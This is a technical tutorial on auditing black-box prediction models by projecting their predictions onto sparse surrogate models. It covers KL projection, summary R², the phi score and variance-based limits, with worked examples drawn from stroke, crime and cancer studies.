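# Auditing which inputs drive a black-box model by projecting its predictions onto a sparse surrogate

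## The question the audit asks and the terms it needs

Projection predictive inference is a method for describing a complicated predictive model with a simpler one. A statistician first builds a model that predicts well, then fits a much smaller model to its predictions instead of to the original data, and reports how closely the smaller model reproduces those predictions. An auditor can use the same procedure on a black box, a model whose predictions are visible to outsiders but whose workings are hidden. If a formula with five inputs reproduces nearly all of the output of a model with fifty, those five are enough to account for the output, at least on the cases the auditor tried.

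In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models on patient records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 people with acute stroke in 36 countries. Some models predict death within six months, and others predict death or dependency at six months. Each takes 25 inputs that doctors recorded at enrolment, including age, sex, level of consciousness, systolic blood pressure and a list of neurological deficits. The auditor, a language model in this study, could submit any patient record, real or invented, and received only the log-odds of the bad outcome. Log-odds are $\log(p/(1-p))$ for a probability $p$, so a 50% risk is 0 and an 80% risk is about 1.39. The auditor could not see the model's weights or files, so it had to work out from the log-odds alone which of the 25 inputs affect the predictions.

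### The terms

The *full model* is the model under audit, for instance a neural network with 25 inputs. Statisticians usually write "reference model", but that term has a stricter meaning. McLatchie, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in projection predictive inference*, reserve it for the best predictor available to the analyst, one the analyst would be happy to use as it stands. An auditor can't assume that the model a hospital bought meets that standard, and a good description of the model has to include its mistakes.

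A *surrogate* is a simpler model that the auditor fits to the full model's predictions, such as a constant plus a weight times age plus a weight for whether the patient was unconscious. This example is also a *submodel*, because it uses a subset of the same 25 inputs, and it is *sparse*, because the subset is small. *Projection* takes a surrogate of a given form and chooses the constant and weights that bring its predictions closest to the full model's. For linear formulas and squared error, this is a projection in the geometric sense. The full model's predictions for $n$ patients are a point in $n$-dimensional space, the predictions the formulas can produce form a flat surface in that space, and projection drops a perpendicular from the point to the surface.

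The *audit sample* is the set of patients on whom the auditor compares the two models. The comparison uses only inputs and predictions, so the patients' outcomes don't need to be known. Liu and Yang scored their surrogates on all 7,686 patients who enrolled from April 1995 onwards, including 108 whose six-month outcome was missing. The auditor chooses the sample, and the audit's result depends on that choice. Woody, Carvalho and Murray (2020) point out in *Model interpretation through lower-dimensional posterior summarization* that fitting over the whole dataset gives a global summary of a model, while fitting over one region of the inputs gives a local summary that may look quite different.

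*Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate reproduces the full model's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. It is easy to confuse with accuracy. In *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik measured both for decision trees they extracted from neural networks. On a heart-disease dataset, their tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases and with the true diagnosis on 81.8%. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree's fidelity was 85.7%, slightly lower than its accuracy of 87.6%.

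The full model shows *reliance* on an input if changing that input, with the others held fixed, changes its output. Take the record of a 70-year-old, enter 80 instead, and leave the other 24 inputs alone. If the log-odds move, the model relies on age. In symbols, the model $f$ relies on input $j$ if there are two values $x_j$ and $x_j'$, and some setting $x_{-j}$ of the other inputs, for which

$$f(x_j, x_{-j}) \neq f(x_j', x_{-j}).$$

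A single such pair proves reliance. Disproving reliance with queries is much harder, because the model might use the input only for a kind of patient the auditor never tried.

Fitting a Bayesian model produces a probability distribution over sets of weights, called the posterior, rather than a single best set. A *posterior draw* is one set of weights sampled from that distribution, and software represents the distribution with many draws. Ten extra years of age might add 0.5 to the log-odds in one draw and 0.6 in another. Projecting each draw separately gives a range for every weight in the surrogate, which shows how far the full model's uncertainty carries over. A commercial model that returns one number per patient provides no draws, so the auditor has only one function to project.

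### Measuring how close two models are

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. Suppose a teacher gives four essays the marks 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5, the squared distances are 9, 1, 1 and 9, and the variance is 5. Ordinary $R^2$ compares a model's squared errors with that spread:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (m_k - g_k)^2}{\sum_k (m_k - \bar{m})^2}.$$

Here $m_k$ is the mark on essay $k$, $g_k$ is the model's guess at that mark and $\bar{m}$ is the mean mark. A model that gives the essays 3, 4, 6 and 7 makes squared errors that total 2, against a total spread of 20, so its $R^2$ is 0.9. A model that gives every essay a 5 has an $R^2$ of 0, and a model that does worse than that has a negative $R^2$.

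Summary $R^2$, the main score of the audit, uses the full model's predictions in place of the teacher's marks. A score against the predictions can differ greatly from a score against the marks, which is why Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, report a model's agreement with human graders separately from their surrogates' fidelity to the model.

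Squared error is less natural when the output is a probability. Moving from a 50% risk of death to 60% is a mild revision, but moving from 89% to 99% cuts the chance of survival to an eleventh of what it was. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes this into account. For a distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

the average, over outcomes drawn from $p$, of how much more probable $p$ made the outcome than $q$ did, on a log scale. If the full model gives a patient an 80% risk and a surrogate gives 70%, the divergence is about 0.026. If the surrogate gives 50%, it is about 0.193. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it isn't symmetric: with the 50% and the 80% swapped, 0.193 becomes 0.223. The projection puts the full model in the place of $p$, so the surrogate pays most for missing what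 the full model thinks likely. For two bell curves of equal width $\sigma$ the divergence is just the squared gap between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$, and minimising it is the same as least squares.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Which inputs matter?" can mean at least three things:

1. Which inputs predict the outcome in the world?
2. Which inputs are enough to reproduce the model's outputs?
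3. Which inputs would the model respond to if someone changed them?

The projection directly answers the question about reproducing outputs. Any conclusion about the world, or about reliance, needs further evidence.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows how the answers can differ. In one experiment, a linear model was trained on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index (BMI) was left out, so the model can't respond to a change in it. But BMI correlates with the inputs the model does receive, so it may well help predict death, and it can certainly help reproduce the model's predictions. If the model used only waist circumference, and the correlation between waist circumference and BMI were 0.9, a linear surrogate given only BMI would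 recover $0.9^2$, or 81%, of the variance of the predictions.

Chen and colleagues compared two versions of Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs. The version that breaks the correlations between inputs gave BMI no credit, while the version that keeps them gave it some. They don't consider either version wrong, because the two suit different purposes. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, and in their test on lending data, resetting the inputs ranked highest by the correlation-breaking version lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than resetting those ranked highest by the other. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response wants to learn about the disease rather than one particular model of it. For that purpose, the correlation-keeping version recovered more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that the researchers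 had used to simulate the response.

An auditor has to state which question an importance score answers before anyone can act on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that split a prediction among its inputs, says that confusing such scores with the effects of changing an input is "a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes domains".

Drawing conclusions about the world from the model is just as risky. In the stroke models without planted errors, Liu and Yang's auditor listed 601 medically unexpected relationships. Before further filtering, only 11% of them held in patients who enrolled later, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs. A model can learn noise, which a faithful surrogate will reproduce. Even a proven reliance on an input is a fact only about the model. If the log-odds fall when the auditor enters a lower blood pressure, lowering a patient's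 blood pressure would not necessarily help.

The phrase "feature selection", common in this literature, can mean finding a minimal set of inputs that predicts well or finding every input statistically related to the outcome. *Projective inference in high-dimensional problems* (Piironen, Paasiniemi and Vehtari, 2020) distinguishes the two, and its method finds a minimal set. If twenty inputs carry the same information, a minimal set may include only one or two of them, so an input's absence doesn't show that it is irrelevant.

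### Where the idea came from

The statistical version began as a response to the cost of measurement. In 1968 Dennis Lindley studied linear regression when some inputs are unavailable at prediction time, and solved the projection exactly for simple linear models. The guide to Kulprit, a current software package for this kind of selection, still gives a similar motive, that 30 measurements per patient may be affordable in a pilot study of 200 patients but not for thousands. Goutis and Robert (1998) and Dupuis and Robert (2003) then introduced projecting a large Bayesian model's posterior onto smaller submodels, using KL divergence as the distance. Projecting one posterior draw at a time made the computation feasible.

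Hahn and Carvalho (2014), in *Decoupling shrinkage and selection in Bayesian linear models*, treated the small model as a summary of the large one. The analyst uses the data only to fit the full regression, then uses the fitted values to search for a sparse formula. On a US crime dataset with 47 observations and 15 inputs, their rule selected the same seven inputs under three sets of prior assumptions. They tracked the loss from simplifying the model with "variation explained", a forerunner of summary $R^2$.

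Piironen and colleagues gave a reason to fit the surrogate to the full model's predictions rather than to the data, which is that a good full model has already filtered out some of the noise. They simulated 30 observations of 500 inputs, of which 150 were relevant. Correlating each input with the full model's predictions separated the relevant inputs from the others much better than correlating it with the raw outcome. Woody and colleagues extended the approach from linear models to flexible regression models in general and allowed the summary to take whatever form suits the question. They also defined the summary $R^2$ that the audit uses.

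The method was originally meant to save on measurements, and for that purpose BMI can replace waist circumference if the predictions barely change. An auditor who makes the same swap may name a variable that the model never receives.

In a parallel line of work, machine-learning researchers have extracted readable rules and trees from trained neural networks since at least the late 1980s. Many early methods worked only on networks that had a particular design or were trained in a particular way. Craven and Shavlik's tree-growing algorithm, from the 1990s, needed only the network's answers. It generated artificial cases, had the network classify them, and grew a tree from the results. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) applied the approach to proprietary risk scores, among them COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They trained one transparent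 model to mimic the score and another to predict the actual outcome, then compared the two to see where what the score tracks differs from what predicts the outcome. *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback–Leibler Projections* (2018) joined the statistical and machine-learning lines by combining the KL projection of Goutis, Dupuis and Robert with LIME, a popular method that fits a small surrogate around a single prediction.

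## How a full model's predictions are projected onto fewer inputs

A projection starts from the full model's posterior draws, an audit sample and a list of inputs to keep. For example, a Bayesian regression might predict death after a stroke from 25 inputs, with 4,000 stored draws of its weights, and an auditor might want to describe the model using only age and four other inputs. The projection returns 4,000 new draws, each with a constant and five weights. Together, these draws describe the model closest to the full one that uses only those five inputs. Finding a good list of five is a separate search problem, so we assume for now that the list is given.

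### The distance to minimise

The auditor can't compare the two models weight by weight, because 20 of the full model's weights have no counterpart in the small model. But both models give a probability distribution for each patient's outcome, and the auditor can compare those. The ideal projection is the distribution $q$ over the surrogate's parameters $\theta_\perp$ whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the full model's:

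$$\min_q \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left( p(\tilde y \mid \mathcal{D}) \,\Big\|\, \int p(\tilde y \mid \theta_\perp)\, q(\theta_\perp)\, d\theta_\perp \right).$$

Here $\tilde y$ stands for outcomes not yet observed, $\mathcal{D}$ is the data used to fit the full model, and $p(\tilde y \mid \mathcal{D})$ is the full model's prediction averaged over its posterior. The integral averages the surrogate's predictions in the same way.

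With $S$ draws $\theta^{(s)}$ from the full model and $n$ cases in the audit sample, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta_\perp^{(1)},\dots,\theta_\perp^{(S)}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left( \frac{1}{S}\sum_s p(\tilde y_i \mid \theta^{(s)}) \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{S}\sum_s p(\tilde y_i \mid \theta_\perp^{(s)}) \right).$$

McLatchie and colleagues call this minimisation infeasible because it runs over all the draws at once. In the stroke example it has 24,000 unknowns, six for each of 4,000 draws. It can't be split into a separate problem for each draw, because the divergence contains the logarithm of an average over draws, so changing the weights in one draw changes the best weights for all the others.

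Goutis and Robert, and then Dupuis and Robert, got around this by swapping the order of integration and minimisation. Instead of averaging over the draws and then minimising, they minimised for each draw and then pooled the results:

$$\theta_\perp^{(s)} = \arg\min_{\theta_\perp} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left( p(\tilde y_i \mid \theta^{(s)}) \,\big\|\, p(\tilde y_i \mid \theta_\perp) \right).$$

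That leaves 4,000 problems with six unknowns each, and each is about as hard as fitting one ordinary regression.

The swap makes the problem slightly stricter, because the surrogate has to reproduce every draw of the full model and not only their average. Suppose the full model has two draws, which give a patient a 30% and a 70% risk of death. A surrogate that gives 50% in both draws matches the average prediction perfectly, so the original objective is zero, but its divergence from each draw is about 0.082. The approximation minimises an upper bound on the original objective. The justification for using it is mostly empirical. McLatchie and colleagues report that it has performed well in earlier experiments.

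### Least squares on the fitted values

When the outcome is a number with normally distributed errors, each of these small problems has an exact solution. Let one draw of the full model predict $f_i$ for case $i$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and let the surrogate predict $g_i$ with noise variance $\sigma_\perp^2$. The divergence for that case is

$$\log\frac{\sigma_\perp}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (f_i - g_i)^2}{2\sigma_\perp^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

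The surrogate's weights appear only in $(f_i - g_i)^2$. Whatever the value of $\sigma_\perp^2$, the best weights are the ones that minimise the sum of those squares, which is ordinary least squares with the full model's fitted values in the place of the outcomes. For draw $s$,

$$\beta_\perp^{(s)} = (X_\perp^\top X_\perp)^{-1} X_\perp^\top f^{(s)},$$

where $X_\perp$ has one row per case and one column per kept input (plus a column of ones for the constant), and $f^{(s)}$ lists the draw's $n$ fitted values. The matrix in front of $f^{(s)}$ is the same for every draw, so the computer works it out once and then does 4,000 multiplications.

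With the weights settled, minimising over the noise variance gives

$$\sigma_\perp^{2\,(s)} = \sigma^{2\,(s)} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i^{(s)} - g_i^{(s)}\right)^2.$$

The surrogate's noise variance is the full model's noise variance plus the average squared gap between the two models' predictions. The added term is never negative, so the surrogate can't be more certain about a new outcome than the full model. Piironen and colleagues see this as a guard against overfitting. They also point out that neither formula requires the full model to be linear, so the fitted values could come from a neural network or a physical simulation.

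### A worked example

Let the full model be $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ with noise variance 1. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 over the audit sample, and their correlation is 0.5. The auditor keeps only $x_1$.

With one centred input, the least-squares coefficient is the covariance of $f$ with $x_1$ divided by the variance of $x_1$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(2x_1 + x_2,\; x_1)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_1)} = \frac{2 + 0.5}{1} = 2.5.$$

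The coefficient rises from 2 to 2.5 because cases with a higher $x_1$ also tend to have a higher $x_2$. When $x_1$ is one unit higher, $x_2$ is half a unit higher on average, which adds 0.5 to the full model's prediction.

The gap between the models is $2x_1 + x_2 - 2.5x_1 = x_2 - 0.5x_1$, the part of $x_2$ that $x_1$ doesn't predict. Its variance is $1 + 0.25 - 0.5 = 0.75$, so the noise variance rises from 1 in the full model to 1.75 in the submodel. The full model accounts for this variation exactly because it includes $x_2$, but the submodel omits $x_2$, so the variation becomes part of its noise.

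The coefficient of 2.5 describes how the full model's predictions differ between cases in the audit sample. An auditor could easily mistake it for the effect of raising $x_1$ by one unit while leaving $x_2$ alone, which is 2. The coefficient depends on how the inputs are correlated in the sample. With the same full model and uncorrelated inputs, the coefficient and the noise variance would both have been 2. With a correlation of −0.5, the coefficient would have been 1.5.

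### Cheaper versions

Projecting every draw becomes slow when the auditor has many submodels to compare. The alternative that takes the least computation is a single-point projection, which McLatchie and colleagues credit to Tran and co-workers (2012). It averages the full model's predictive distribution over all the draws and finds one set of surrogate parameters to match that average.

A second draw added to the worked example shows what this loses. Let it be $1.6x_1 + 1.4x_2$, again with noise variance 1.

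| Projection onto $x_1$ | Coefficient | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| Draw $2x_1 + x_2$ | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Draw $1.6x_1 + 1.4x_2$ | 2.3 | 2.47 |
| Single point, from both draws | 2.4 | 2.12 |

The noise variance of 2.12 is the sum of the original noise (1), the gap between the averaged model and its projection (1.08) and the disagreement between the two draws (0.04). The overall spread of the predictions is right, because the separate projections have an average noise variance of 2.11 and the difference between their coefficients adds the other 0.01. But an auditor who sees only the single point can't tell that the coefficient could have been 2.3 or 2.5. The prediction also has to be a single bell curve, even if the full model's draws form two separate groups.

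Clustering, which Piironen and colleagues introduced, is a compromise between single-point and draw-by-draw projection. An algorithm clusters draws that make similar predictions, and the auditor does a single-point projection for each cluster, weighted by the number of draws in it. The clustering uses only predictions, so it doesn't require access to the full model's weights. Using one cluster is equivalent to single-point projection, and using as many clusters as draws is equivalent to draw-by-draw projection.

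Piironen and colleagues compared projecting draw by draw, with clusters of draws, and with a single point. They used simulated data with 50 cases in two classes and 30 inputs, three of them informative, and projected a logistic regression onto two of the informative inputs. The single point gave probabilities very close to the draw-by-draw ones, and with ten clusters they saw no practical difference. They estimated that repeating the projection for every submodel size, with each case left out in turn, would take 25 to 50 minutes draw by draw and 4 to 8 seconds with clusters.

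The centre of a cluster can still misrepresent its members, particularly when the posterior is skewed or has several peaks. McLatchie and colleagues think this bias is mostly harmless when comparing submodels, because it affects them all similarly. They use about 20 clusters for the search, 400 individual draws to measure how well the submodels predict, and every draw for the final projection. They advise against using clusters to measure predictive performance, although Piironen and colleagues had considered five to ten enough for making predictions.

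### Why not refit on the data?

The projection fits the five-input regression to the full model's predictions, because a regression fitted to the patients' outcomes would describe the patients instead of the model. If the full model wrongly treats high blood pressure as protective, the projection keeps that error, whereas a regression fitted to outcomes may correct it, and the auditor would never find it.

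Statisticians who care only about the patients also have reasons to avoid refitting. They have already used the data to help choose the five inputs, and refitting would use the same outcomes again to estimate the weights, as if they had chosen the inputs in advance. Woody and colleagues call this "posterior hacking". A projection uses the outcomes once, to fit the full model, and then works only from the fitted model. It also carries over the full model's uncertainty about which inputs matter. In Woody and colleagues' analysis of the US crime data, the projected intervals were wider than the refitted ones, and the projected estimates were closer to zero.

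The remaining argument is that a good full model has filtered out noise. Piironen and colleagues worked out when this helps. Let the outcomes have noise variance $\sigma^2$ around their true means. Let the full model's fitted values miss those means by a systematic error $b$ plus independent random errors with variance $\tau^2$. For a linear submodel with $k$ weights and $n$ cases, fitting to the fitted values instead of the outcomes reduces the expected squared prediction error by

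$$\frac{k}{n}\left(\sigma^2 - \tau^2\right) - \frac{1}{n}\lVert b \rVert_P^2,$$

where $\lVert b \rVert_P^2$ is the squared length of the part of $b$ that the submodel can reproduce. With ten weights, 50 cases, $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\tau^2 = 0.3$ and no systematic error, the gain is 0.14. With 5,000 cases it is 0.0014. A badly biased full model makes the gain negative.

Projection has no advantage over refitting when the full model is an ordinary least-squares regression on the same cases, with no prior to shrink its weights. Projecting that model onto some of its inputs gives exactly the same weights as refitting on those inputs. The filtering has to come from something the full model adds, such as a good prior or information from the inputs that the submodel drops.

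Using the full model did help in a simulation with 50 cases and 500 inputs, 50 of which were relevant. For comparison, Piironen and colleagues used the raw outcomes to select inputs, then refitted without penalizing the weights. The larger refitted models overfitted, and most underestimated the noise. The projected submodels just moved closer to the full model as inputs were added.

### When the projected posterior is too narrow

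Woody and colleagues describe the uncertainty estimates from a projection as valid. The developers of projpred, an R package that carries out these projections, more cautiously call inference after selection "(approximately) valid". A projection's intervals may still be too narrow, even when they are wider than those from refitting the smaller model.

The coefficients of a projected model can hide the full model's uncertainty about dropped inputs. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated with unit variance, the noise variance is 1, and the full model is unsure about the effect of $x_2$, so that one draw is $2x_1 + x_2$ and another is $2x_1 + 3x_2$. Both draws project to a coefficient of 2 on $x_1$. The uncertainty about $x_2$ affects only the projected model's noise variance, which is 2 for the first draw and 10 for the second.

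McLatchie and colleagues produced a large version of this with 100 observations of 95 inputs, of which only 15 were relevant. They gave the weights independent normal priors, which are prone to overfitting with so many inputs, and projected the result onto the 15 relevant ones. The posteriors for the coefficients they plotted became much narrower, and the noise estimate grew. They present this as overconfidence, but the plot alone is weak evidence for that, because the coefficients also moved closer to their true values, and a narrow interval around the right answer is not a fault. They note that the coefficients probably moved closer because the projection was onto the true set of inputs.

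Their calibration test is more convincing. They simulated many datasets, each with 100 observations, 70 normally distributed inputs and a yes-or-no treatment. The treatment and ten of the inputs affected the outcome. For each dataset they fitted a full model, selected a submodel that had to include the treatment, and recorded where the true treatment effect fell within the projected posterior. If the posterior is calibrated, the true effect falls in each tenth of it equally often across the datasets.

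With independent normal priors, the true effect fell in the tails of the projected posterior too often, so the posterior was overconfident. With the R2D2 prior, which is set on the share of variance the model explains and holds irrelevant weights near zero, the projected posterior was well calibrated. Both runs used the same draw-by-draw approximation and the same kind of search, so neither can be the main cause of the overconfidence here. It came from the full model's large uncertainty about irrelevant inputs, which the projection moved into the noise.

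The projection minimises a distance between predictions, so there is no general guarantee for the coefficients, even with a good prior. An auditor who wanted to treat the range of a projected weight as a confidence interval for an effect in patients would need both a calibration test like this one and a causal argument.

### Classifiers and other kinds of outcome

For a yes-or-no outcome, the projection is still a regression on the full model's predictions. Ordinary logistic regression finds the weights that make the observed zeros and ones most probable. The projection replaces each zero or one with the full model's probability, so a patient with an 80% predicted risk of death counts as 0.8 of a death and 0.2 of a survival. These weights have no closed-form solution, so the software finds them by solving a series of weighted least-squares problems.

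The projection can become unstable when the full model gives probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Piironen and colleagues saw some overfitting in such cases and found that a small penalty on large weights made the calculation more stable.

Weber, Glass and Vehtari (2023), in *Projection predictive variable selection for discrete response families with finite support*, extended the exact method to outcomes with several categories. They copy each case once per category and weight each copy by the full model's probability for that category. If the full model gives a patient probabilities of 88%, 10% and 2% for three types of kidney cancer, that patient becomes three rows with weights 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. The surrogate is the weighted maximum-likelihood fit to all the rows. They tested this on 285 patients, with a full model that used seven clinical variables and every pairwise interaction. The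 submodel they chose kept two yes-or-no inputs, which record whether the cancer had spread to nearby lymph nodes and whether there were distant metastases within six months of diagnosis. Its predictions fit in a table with four rows, in which the probability of the most common type is 88% for a patient with neither and 63% for a patient with both.

Most such models first add up a score, such as the log-odds, and then convert it to probabilities. It is faster to project the score itself. *Latent Space Projection Predictive Inference* (Catalina, Bürkner and Vehtari, 2021) does this by treating the score as if it had normal errors, which brings back the least-squares formula. This approach also covers survival times and other outcomes that the original method couldn't handle. One justification for the approximation, given in the documentation on the website of Stan, a language for Bayesian models,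 is that the logistic distribution behind the log-odds is close to a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.6.

Weber and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 simulated datasets with five ordered categories. The methods usually agreed, and where they differed, the exact method more often predicted better with few inputs. Its median running time was 14.6 minutes, compared with 1.5 minutes for the score-based method. On harder models the ranking can reverse. Catalina and colleagues modelled egg fertility in the kākāpō, an endangered parrot, with a separate baseline for each of 211 birds. The original projection had trouble converging and never matched the full model's predictive performance, but the score-based projection did match it. They warn that their score-based method may do worse when the scores are far from normally distributed.

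The choice of scale also affects how heavily each mistake counts. Suppose the full model gives one patient a 99.9% risk and the surrogate gives 99%, while for another patient the full model gives 80% and the surrogate 50%. The gaps on the log-odds scale are 2.31 and 1.39, so least squares penalises the first mistake nearly three times as heavily as the second. KL divergence on the probabilities penalises the second about 29 times as heavily as the first. An auditor who receives only log-odds, as in the stroke study, can convert them to probabilities and use either measure. Least squares on the log-odds suits an audit of how the model adds up its evidence, but if a hospital acts on the probabilities, KL divergence is closer to what matters for patients.

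### Densities and clusters

The method also works on data that isn't divided into inputs and outcomes. Bolfarine, Lopes and Carvalho (2025) do this in *Lower-dimensional posterior density and cluster summaries for overparameterized Bayesian models*, where they project a flexible model of how a set of measurements is distributed onto a mixture of a few bell curves. They sample artificial measurements from the full model, fit mixtures with one curve, two curves and so on, and look for the smallest number of curves at which the KL divergence is close to zero. In a simulation with 600 observations from a mixture of five curves, two of them centred on the same value, this gave five curves under all three flexible models they tried.

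Repeating the fit for each posterior draw shows the uncertainty. On the speeds of 82 galaxies, a standard test dataset, this gave mixtures of three and four curves with a 95% band around each. It also gave each galaxy a score for how uncertain its group is, which is the share of draws that put it outside its most common group. The full model in this example estimated the overall distribution well but tended to produce far too many groups to give a usable grouping by itself.

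## What summary R² measures

Summary $R^2$ is ordinary $R^2$ with the full model's predictions in place of the outcomes. If the full model predicts $f_i$ for case $i$ of the audit sample and the surrogate predicts $g_i$, then

$$R^2_g = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean of the full model's predictions. Woody and colleagues pair this score with another, $\phi$, for models with normally distributed errors:

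$$\phi_g = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - g_i)^2} - 1.$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome for case $i$ and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the full model's noise. The square root is the surrogate's typical error in predicting outcomes, so $\phi$ is roughly how much wider the prediction intervals become when the surrogate replaces the full model. If the outcomes are missing, the analyst can simulate them from the full model.

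The same surrogate can look good on summary $R^2$ and much worse on $\phi$. For example, let the full model again be $2x_1 + x_2$, with noise variance 1 and unit-variance inputs whose correlation is 0.5. Its predictions have variance $4 + 1 + 2 = 7$. The best surrogate that uses only $x_1$ is $2.5x_1$, which misses the predictions by 0.75 in mean square, so summary $R^2$ is $1 - 0.75/7$, or 89%. But the error variance for outcomes rises from 1 to 1.75, so $\phi = \sqrt{1.75} - 1$, and the intervals are 32% wider.

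When the outcomes follow the full model's own distribution, the scores are linked by

$$\phi_g = \sqrt{1 + (1 - R^2_g)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\sigma^2}} - 1.$$

The same surrogate would widen the intervals by only 1.5% if the noise had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, because the missing input would add little to the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would make them almost nine times as wide. Summary $R^2$ would be 89% in every case. It suits an auditor who wants to describe the model, but $\phi$ is better for someone who wants to replace it.

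With real outcomes, $\phi$ also reflects the full model's mistakes. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and the truth is $2x_1$ plus noise of variance 1, but the full model predicts $2x_1 + x_2$. The full model's error variance is 2 and that of the surrogate $2x_1$ is 1, so $\phi$ is about −29%, and dropping $x_2$ looks like an improvement. Summary $R^2$ is 80%, because a fifth of the variance in the predictions comes from the model's mistaken use of $x_2$.

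Summary $R^2$ and $\phi$ both have posterior distributions, because each posterior draw of the full model has its own predictions and its own $\sigma$. The auditor projects each draw and computes both scores for it. If another draw of the correlated example is $1.6x_1 + 1.4x_2$, its projection onto $x_1$ has a summary $R^2$ of 78% and intervals 57% wider. A model that returns only one prediction per case gives a single summary $R^2$, and no $\phi$ unless the auditor can estimate the noise from outcomes.

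### Fifteen predictors of crime, reduced to six

Woody and colleagues first applied the two scores to the US crime data, which cover 47 states in 1960 and 15 possible predictors of the crime rate. Their full model was a linear regression with a horseshoe prior, which pulls weak coefficients close to zero and leaves strong ones mostly unchanged. They generated a series of ever smaller formulas, projected the posterior draws onto each, and plotted the distributions of both scores against the number of predictors kept. They recommended the six-predictor formula, which retained about 95% of the variance of the full model's predictions and widened the prediction intervals by about 5% on average.

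Those figures imply that the predictions had roughly twice the variance of the noise. If the ratio had been 20, the same summary R² of 95% would have widened the intervals by about 41%. In Woody and colleagues' model of California house prices, a linear surrogate had a summary R² of 66% and widened the intervals by about 57%.

Two of the crime predictors, police spending in 1960 and in 1959, are highly correlated. In the full model, the posterior for each coefficient has one peak near zero and another away from it, because the data aren't enough to determine how to divide the weight between the two years. When the surrogate shrinks from ten predictors to nine, the 1959 figure drops out, and the 1960 coefficient's distribution loses its peak near zero and moves to higher values. Woody and colleagues count this as a gain in power. But it gives an auditor reason for caution, because the surrogate's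 coefficient reflects both years of spending together, and the full model left more uncertainty about the 1960 figure.

For comparison, Woody and colleagues refitted the six-predictor regression to the crime rates with a flat prior. The refit's narrower intervals and larger estimates may therefore come partly from dropping the horseshoe prior, not only from using the outcomes twice. Most projected coefficients stayed close to those of the full model, which is more informative than the comparison with the refit. The largest exception was 1960 police spending.

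Hahn and Carvalho had analysed the same data with variation explained, which they defined as

$$\rho^2_g = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f) + \sigma^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - g_i)^2}.$$

Including the noise in the denominator makes the score comparable to the ordinary $R^2$ of a regression. In the two-input example, the full model scores $7/8$, or 87.5%, and the surrogate on $x_1$ scores $7/8.75$, or 80%. Oddly, a surrogate with no inputs still scores $7/15$, or 47%.

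Their plot shows the mean of $\rho^2$ and a 90% interval for each number of inputs, with a horizontal line at the full model's mean. They report the smallest model whose interval includes the line. This rule selected seven predictors of crime, one more than Woody and colleagues chose with the same prior.

Such a rule accepts summaries with fewer inputs as the full model becomes less certain, because the intervals widen. On a protein dataset with 88 inputs, Hahn and Carvalho selected seven inputs using 96 observations. After they removed 16 observations at random, the plots supported six inputs, and models with four or five were competitive. Accepting a smaller summary may be sensible for a scientist with limited data, but it is a drawback in an audit, because uncertainty about a model's weights doesn't make the model any simpler.

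### The ceiling for a set of inputs

However flexible a surrogate is, its inputs limit how well it can score. Let $X_S$ be the inputs it keeps, and let $m_S = \mathrm{E}[f \mid X_S]$ be the full model's average prediction among cases with the same values of those inputs. Any surrogate $g$ built from $X_S$ has to give all of these cases the same prediction, and the best choice under squared error is their average. For any other choice,

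$$\mathrm{E}(f - g)^2 = \mathrm{E}(f - m_S)^2 + \mathrm{E}(m_S - g)^2.$$

There is no cross term, because $f - m_S$ averages zero among cases that share the kept values, while $m_S - g$ is constant among them. Dividing by the variance of $f$ splits the surrogate's shortfall into two parts:

$$1 - R^2_g = \underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid X_S)]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}}_{\text{missing inputs}} + \underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{E}(m_S - g)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}}_{\text{restricted form}}.$$

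A surrogate free to take any form could remove the part due to its restricted form, but not the part due to missing inputs. The highest possible score is therefore

$$\max_g R^2_g = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[f \mid X_S])}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

Engineers call these quantities Sobol' indices and use them to find which inputs drive a simulation's output. Mazo (2024), in *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis*, defines the closed index of a group of inputs as $\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[f \mid X_S])$. The total index of a group is the average variance that remains once all the other inputs are known. The ceiling is the closed index of the kept inputs divided by the variance of $f$, and the shortfall due to missing inputs is the total index of the dropped inputs divided by the same variance. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) uses the name "explanatory power" for the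 closed index.

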